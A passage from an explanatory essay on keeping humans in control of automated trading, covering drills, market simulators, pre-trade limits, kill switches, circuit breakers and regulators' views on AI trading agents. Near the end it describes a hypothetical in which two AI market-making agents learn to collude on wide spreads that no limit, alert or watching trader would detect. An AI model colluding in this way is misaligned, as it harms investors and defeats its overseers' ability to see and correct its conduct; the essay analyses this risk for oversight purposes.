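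A test of 16 active Boeing 747 pilots found a similar difference. They could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and steering guidance both off. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. They thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% with the least automation.

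In the proposed compulsory "AI-off" exercises, a morning of placing orders by hand would mostly give traders practice at placing orders. It might be more useful to leave the algorithm running and regularly ask traders what its position should be before showing them the real figure.

### Rehearsals in finance

Trading firms and regulators already hold exercises, but few of these exercises show whether people perform better afterwards. For example, a rehearsal with its lawyers led Tyler Capital to tighten some procedures, but it did not test whether staff would handle the next failure faster.

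Whole industries rehearse too. The Bank of England runs SIMEX, an exercise in which banks, exchanges and the authorities practise responding to a severe disruption. In the United States, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) has run the Quantum Dawn exercises since 2011, mostly on cyberattacks and other outages. Participants practise sharing information and coordinating decisions with organisations they rarely deal with in a crisis.

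Organisers of such exercises typically publish the number of participants and the lessons they drew. Neither shows that a real crisis would go better, although high attendance shows that firms take the exercise seriously, and the lessons can be useful, such as discovering that a contact list is out of date. The scenarios also tend to involve systems that stop working rather than a working market that is falling fast.

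Norman (2016), in *Human traders need new tools*, measured how 32 professional traders and finance doctoral students traded at live prices, recording 150 sessions of at least two hours each over six weeks. They made better decisions when he linked them in groups or gave them software that helped correct bad habits. He tested these tools in ordinary markets and did not train people for crashes, but similar recordings could show how long a trainee takes to react to a simulated fault.

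Good drills also need a supply of realistic faults. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, suggests that the trading industry collect reports of mistakes the way aviation does. Aviation staff can report their own errors anonymously and use proof of the report to avoid penalties for unintended violations. If trading firms reported near misses in the same way, trainers at other firms could turn each one into a drill.

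American rules require some market makers to quote prices continuously. Clearfield and colleagues also say that a firm that suspects a fault may therefore keep trading because it fears punishment for stopping. No simulator removes that fear, so even a trader who has practised using the kill switch may hesitate. The drill should therefore include the managers and compliance staff who would have to defend the decision to stop.

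Practice also costs money. A trading firm that takes its best people off the desk for a day may lose business to rivals. Min and Borch point out that most organisations known for high reliability are public bodies that rarely face competition. Drills can also cause accidents, as happened at Knight in 2011 when leftover test data caused one.

### Why a replayed crash is not enough

The simplest way to simulate a market crash is to replay the prices from a real one. This works for practising how to spot a fall, but less well for practising how to respond, because recorded prices don't react to what the trainee does.

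Suppose a trainee wants to sell 40,000 shares, and the order book contains offers to buy 10,000 at each of four prices: $49.00, $48.50, $48.00 and $47.50. A crude replay might let the trainee sell all 40,000 at $49.00, for $1.96 million. A better one would fill the four offers in turn, for $1.93 million. In either replay, the recorded price might return to $50 a minute later, as if the sale had never happened. In a real market, other traders would have seen the price drop from $49.00 to $47.50, and some might have cancelled their own offers or begun to sell.

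A replay can therefore leave trainees believing that selling in a hurry costs little. It can also reward recklessness. Anyone who buys halfway through a replay of the 2010 Flash Crash will make money, because prices recovered that day.

Flight is easier to simulate than a market because an aircraft's response to its controls follows from physics that engineers can measure. Even then, simulating what happens after a stall requires a special model. A market simulator requires a model of how other people and their algorithms respond, and those people may behave differently next time.

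One approach is an agent-based simulator, in which each simulated trader is a small program with its own rules. In the example above, the simulator might contain three kinds of trader:

- Market makers cancel their offers when the price falls by more than 2%.
- Trend followers sell after a fall.
- Long-term investors buy when the price is more than 5% below where it started.

The trainee's sale takes the price from $49.00 to $47.50, a fall of about 3%. The market makers leave, and the trend followers' sales take the price down to $46.50. This is just over 5% below the starting price, so the long-term investors start buying and the fall ends. If the designer had set the market makers' limit at 4%, they would have stayed, and the price might have stopped at $47.50. The designer's choice between two plausible limits can therefore decide whether the trainee faces a crash or a smaller fall.

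In the simulations by Aldrich and colleagues, the frequency of crashes also depended heavily on how active ordinary traders were. Trainees would learn that crashes hardly ever happen if those traders were very active, but would learn to expect crashes if the traders were less active.

Designers can check a simulator by comparing it with real markets. For example, its price changes should have fat tails, and large orders should move its prices by realistic amounts. But most of the data come from ordinary days. The versions with limits of 2% and 4% would behave identically on any day when the price fell by no more than 2%, so designers couldn't use such days to tell which version is right, however many they had. Real crashes are a better test, but there are few of them, and researchers still disagree about what caused the best-studied one.

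People could play some of the roles in a simulated crash. Cartlidge and Cliff's laboratory markets mixed students with trading robots, and a firm could ask experienced traders to play the market makers in a drill. These traders might respond in ways that no programmer had thought of, but they might also take more risks than they would with their own firm's money.

Some recent simulations use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as traders. These agents can respond to news reports and rumours, which fixed rules can't easily do, so they could make drills more varied. Validation is still a problem, because an agent can give a sensible reason for selling even when real traders would act differently. Agents built on the same model may also react more alike than real traders do, and so produce crashes too easily.

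A firm that doesn't know which simulator is right could train people in both the market with the 2% limit and the one with the 4% limit, in random order and without telling them which they were in. Trainees would then have to watch how the market responded to their first sales before deciding how fast to sell the rest. This would resemble the varied practice that helped the Delft pilots, although nobody has shown that it works for traders.

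### Which parts of a crisis can people rehearse?

People can practise disconnecting a faulty trading system without a model of the market. A firm can run a copy of its system, introduce a fault without warning, and time how long people take to notice the position, decide to act and stop the orders. It can also rehearse who has the authority to stop trading, who calls the exchange and how to restart safely.

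Such drills should include false alarms and count them in the score. Otherwise, a trainee could get a perfect score by pressing the kill switch every time. Faced with ten faults and ten days that were merely busy, that trainee would catch every fault but also stop the firm's trading ten times for no reason.

Selling the unwanted shares afterwards is harder to rehearse because the result depends on how the simulated market reacts. Drills that teach everyone to pull out quickly could also make a market-wide fall worse, for the reasons Min and Borch give.

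Recognising a new kind of financial crisis is harder still. Trainers can rehearse a known pattern, such as lenders demanding more collateral and forcing borrowers to sell, but a scenario can include only the connections its writers have thought of. A scenario written in 2006 from the experience of 1998 would probably have treated automated share funds as safe in a credit crisis. The Delft experiment gives little reason to expect that practice with known problems will help much with an unrelated one.

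Firms could test how well the simpler drills work by randomly assigning staff to predictable or varied ones. Six months later, they could introduce an unfamiliar fault into a test system instead of waiting for a real one. If varied drills raised the share of people who stopped the fault in time from 50% to 70%, a trial would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few high-frequency trading firms are that large, so several would have to take part.

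## What do firms and regulators use in place of a watching person?

Drills help only with failures that leave people time to act. For faster failures, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and firms and exchanges now have several. These safeguards still depend on people, but mostly on decisions made before or after the critical seconds.

| Safeguard | How fast it acts | What people still decide |
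|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Before an order leaves the firm, usually within microseconds | Where to set the limit |
| Automatic loss or position limit | As soon as the firm's records show a breach | What to do with the shares, and when to restart |
| Alert | Within five seconds, under European rules | Whether anything is wrong, and how to respond |
| Kill switch | Almost immediately, once someone uses it | When to use it, and how much to stop |
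| Exchange circuit breaker | Automatically, once the price reaches a threshold | How to trade when the market reopens |
| Deliberate delay | On every order, often for less than a millisecond | How long the delay should be |

### Stopping an order before it leaves the firm

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on each order before it reaches the exchange. In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to block orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range, and to cap the number of messages they send. Britain kept the standard when it left the EU, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives the British text. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits or that look like errors or duplicates.

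A trader can override a soft block, which is essentially a warning, but not a hard block. When a Citigroup trader entered a mistaken order in 2022, hard blocks stopped more than half of it, but the trader overrode the soft blocks. The resulting crash led the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, to review firms' controls together with national regulators.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on that review. It isn't binding, but it explains what supervisors should expect. Firms must have hard blocks, and a control that the trading desk can override doesn't count as one. Traders must not get round a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, preferably ones that take some effort to dismiss, for example by retyping the order's details. Such a block would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to notice the wrong box, though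 someone who is sure of a number may just retype it.

Checking each order separately is not enough. If the market maker's faulty algorithm buys 1,000 shares a second in orders of 100, a maximum order size of 500 shares would never block it. Knight's router similarly kept sending orders long after it had bought what the customer wanted. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order as well as the smaller orders it is split into, and to add up the smaller orders in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

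These checks also need reliable data. When Citigroup's price feed failed, its system substituted a price of −1. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the industry body that supervises American brokers, recommends having a sensible substitute ready, such as the previous day's closing price.

### Limits on losses and positions

A limit on the firm's total position would stop the faulty algorithm in the example after one second if it were set at 1,000 shares, or after 50 seconds if it were set at 50,000. A low limit protects the firm better but interrupts profitable trading on busy days, so traders have a reason to want it raised. FINRA has found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their type of business, and firms that raised limits temporarily without making sure they returned to normal.

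RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Trading has already stopped by then, so that person can take time to decide.

A position limit needs only a count of shares, but a loss limit also needs correct prices. When the whole market is falling, a loss limit can also stop an algorithm that is working correctly, and the fall can get worse if many firms stop at once. After an algorithm is stopped, the firm still owns the shares it has bought, and someone has to decide whether to sell them quickly or wait.

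### Alerts and kill switches

RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time during the hours when it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader must do this monitoring. ESMA adds that the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough for the risk control role, and that an IT department usually lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

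RTS 6 requires the monitoring system to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds on average, a small part of its total loss. But RTS 6 sets no such deadline for the person who receives the alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible. At Citigroup, alerts appeared within seconds, but more than ten minutes passed before anyone discovered the mistake, so a faster alert would hardly have helped.

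The American rule requires brokers to make sure that surveillance staff immediately receive reports of completed trades, but it doesn't require two independent sets of people to monitor algorithms as they trade.

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, on every exchange it uses, as soon as someone decides to act. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one source of orders without stopping the rest. ESMA expects a firm that rents algorithms to be able to suspend them without asking the supplier.

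A kill switch cannot reverse trades already made. RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which may be difficult for a large market maker during a crash. Each firm must therefore write a policy on when to use its kill switch. A clear rule, which Knight lacked, would spare staff from weighing the firm's interests against the market's while the position grows.

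### What must the staff know?

*General organisational requirements*, a chapter of RTS 6, requires firms to employ enough people who understand the algorithms, the strategies and the monitoring systems. Firms must train them continuously and evaluate their skills regularly. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up on alerts and enough authority to challenge traders.

RTS 6 comes closest to requiring crash drills in its business continuity rules. Firms must plan for various disruptions, train staff to carry out the plans and test the plans every year. The listed scenarios mostly concern the loss of something, such as a data centre or a supplier, rather than a market crash. Even at a firm that meets the yearly requirement, staff could forget much of what they practised between tests.

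Firms must also check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they processed in the previous six months. This test is sensible after a turbulent period but weaker after a quiet one. If a firm's busiest day in a quiet period brought 10 million messages, it would test for 20 million, which might be too few for a crash.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate automatic pre-trade controls, but at some of them, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to question it effectively, and some firms' simulated tests covered too few market conditions. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances about compliance, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied on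 documents, data and meetings, so it didn't measure how quickly anyone at these firms would notice a fault.

Britain has so far changed little in RTS 6. An October 2025 amendment reworded the article on yearly self-assessments but left the duties on monitoring, alerts and kill switches unchanged. Exchanges have similar duties under a companion standard, RTS 7. The FCA's *General monitoring obligations* requires them to watch orders in real time, limit message flow and produce their own alerts within five seconds. The FCA has proposed moving provisions of RTS 7 into its own rulebook, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* explains.

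### Do circuit breakers calm a market?

An exchange's circuit breaker can stop other people's selling, which a firm's own safeguards can't do. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate rules, which regulators introduced after the Flash Crash, pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

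The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so prices usually kept falling after the pause but never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody knows what prices would have done without it. The much shorter pause of 2010 came just before a recovery, but one case can't show whether pauses calm markets.

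China's experience was very different. Its market-wide circuit breaker, which came into force in January 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. When trading resumed after the pause on 7 January, prices took only about two minutes to reach the second threshold. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

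The thresholds were probably part of the problem. A share index that starts at 100 and has fallen to 95 needs to lose only another 2.1% to reach 93, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. In the United States, an index that has fallen to 93 must lose another 6.5% to reach 87, and even then the market closes for only 15 minutes. But Chinese traders also had reason to sell because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

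Economists call a rush to trade before a halt the "magnet effect", because the threshold for a halt seems to pull prices towards it. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing describe how it could happen in a theoretical paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Suppose an optimistic investor has borrowed money to buy shares. The investor can't sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so it is safer to sell some shares beforehand. More pessimistic investors then set the price, so it falls and a halt becomes more likely.

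Evidence from real markets is mixed. Abad and Pascual's *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* found no support for the effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction and then resumes trading. The absence of the effect where interruptions are short fits the idea that people rush to sell when they fear being shut out for a long time. March 2020 provides little evidence about the effect, because on three of the four days the market reached the threshold within about six minutes of opening, leaving little time for a rush to develop.

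Pauses can also interfere with one another, because people need reliable prices to make use of the time a pause gives them. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, so market makers couldn't easily work out what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

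Deliberate delays are much shorter. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. In that time, the exchange can update the prices of certain standing orders before a faster trader takes advantage of them. The delay reduces the value of a tiny head start, but it doesn't help a person who is watching, because a human reaction takes more than 500 times as long.

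### How far do AI agents trade on their own?

Most of these safeguards were designed for algorithms that follow fixed strategies. An AI agent is more flexible because it can plan and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

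A later survey by the Bank and the FCA found that firms widely used agents but seldom gave them full control. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the whole survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covered financial services generally, so the share among trading firms could be quite different.

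AI can influence trades without placing the orders. ESMA describes firms that use advanced AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then acts on, often with no person in between. If the AI learns as it goes, many small adjustments could add up to a large change that nobody has tested. ESMA wants firms to allow for this when they set their pre-trade limits. It also notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as "high-risk", so the Act's strictest duties, including human oversight, don't apply.

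Breeden told the forum that relying on a person to be involved in every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about payments as well as trading, and she called for better governance and accountability. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models. The Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, so CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called the speech a potential shift.

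Her main worry about trading was that many agents might react to the same event in the same way. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to this herding. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned of herding in November 2026.

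Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents could amplify shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect, and that heads of trading would be responsible for the results (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises his concerns as collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the full Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different firms might affect markets when they respond to similar information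 (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Collusion would be especially hard for a person to spot. Suppose two agents make a market in the same share, and each could attract more trades by narrowing the gap between its buying and selling prices. Each learns that when it does this, the other narrows its gap too, and both make less profit. They might both settle on a wide gap without exchanging a message. Every order would pass the pre-trade limits, no alert would sound, and a trader watching either agent would see steady profits.

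### Slow the market, automate the safeguards or hold people responsible?

One response is to slow trading down. In a 2011 speech, *The race to zero*, the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane suggested minimum resting periods, which would require an order to stay in the book for a set time before the trader could cancel it. The European Parliament backed a half-second minimum in 2012, but the final law left it out.

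A resting period would expose market makers to larger losses. In the example from the first section, the firm earns €10 on 100 shares. If bad news cuts the shares' value to €4.30 each and the firm can't cancel its offer to buy at €4.60, it loses €30, the profit from three successful rounds. It would protect itself by offering worse prices all the time. The experts who advised the Foresight review doubted that resting periods would help, largely for this reason.

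Batch auctions avoid that problem. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed them in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as 100 milliseconds, and execute them all at a single price. A firm 46 microseconds faster than its rival, the median gap in the London races, would benefit only when news arrived in the last 46 microseconds of the period, or about one time in 2,200. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending such races would cut the cost of liquidity by about 17%.

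Batch auctions wouldn't make markets much easier to oversee, though they may well make them fairer and cheaper. Ten auctions a second are still too many for a person to follow, and a faulty algorithm can still buy too many shares in an auction. Slowing trading to a pace people can follow wouldn't guarantee successful oversight either, as Citigroup's slow algorithm showed.

Automated safeguards deal with speed more directly. A computer can enforce a position limit every time, while a person may get bored or hope that the price will recover. But a computer can only apply a test someone has thought of, and a market-wide emergency is hard to define in advance. A kill switch for faulty AI models, for example, would have to distinguish a fault from a justified reaction to terrible news. Regulators needed months to explain the Flash Crash, so a switch that acted within seconds would probably have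 to rely on prices and trading volumes, which would make it much like an ordinary circuit breaker. If it relied on subtler signs, most of its warnings could be false, because real crashes are rare.

Others would accept that people can't control trading as it happens but still hold them responsible for it. The American market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. According to Legal 500, the FCA wants senior managers to be personally responsible for their firms' AI systems.

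Formal responsibility may change very little. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the collapse. The SEC found that the certificate didn't state that the firm's controls complied with the rule, and that he hadn't noticed the error. It could also be unfair to blame a manager if two agents learn to collude without being told to, since nobody at the firm chose the collusion or could see it. And a penalty comes too late for investors who sold at the bottom of a crash.

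The case for holding managers accountable is stronger for decisions they had plenty of time to make. Nobody at Citigroup could reasonably have checked each of the algorithm's sales, but managers in London had nine years to copy the limit on order value that their New York colleagues introduced in 2013. To make such decisions well, managers need to hear about faults before they cause disasters. The FCA plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses, which could prompt other firms to find and fix similar weaknesses in their own systems.
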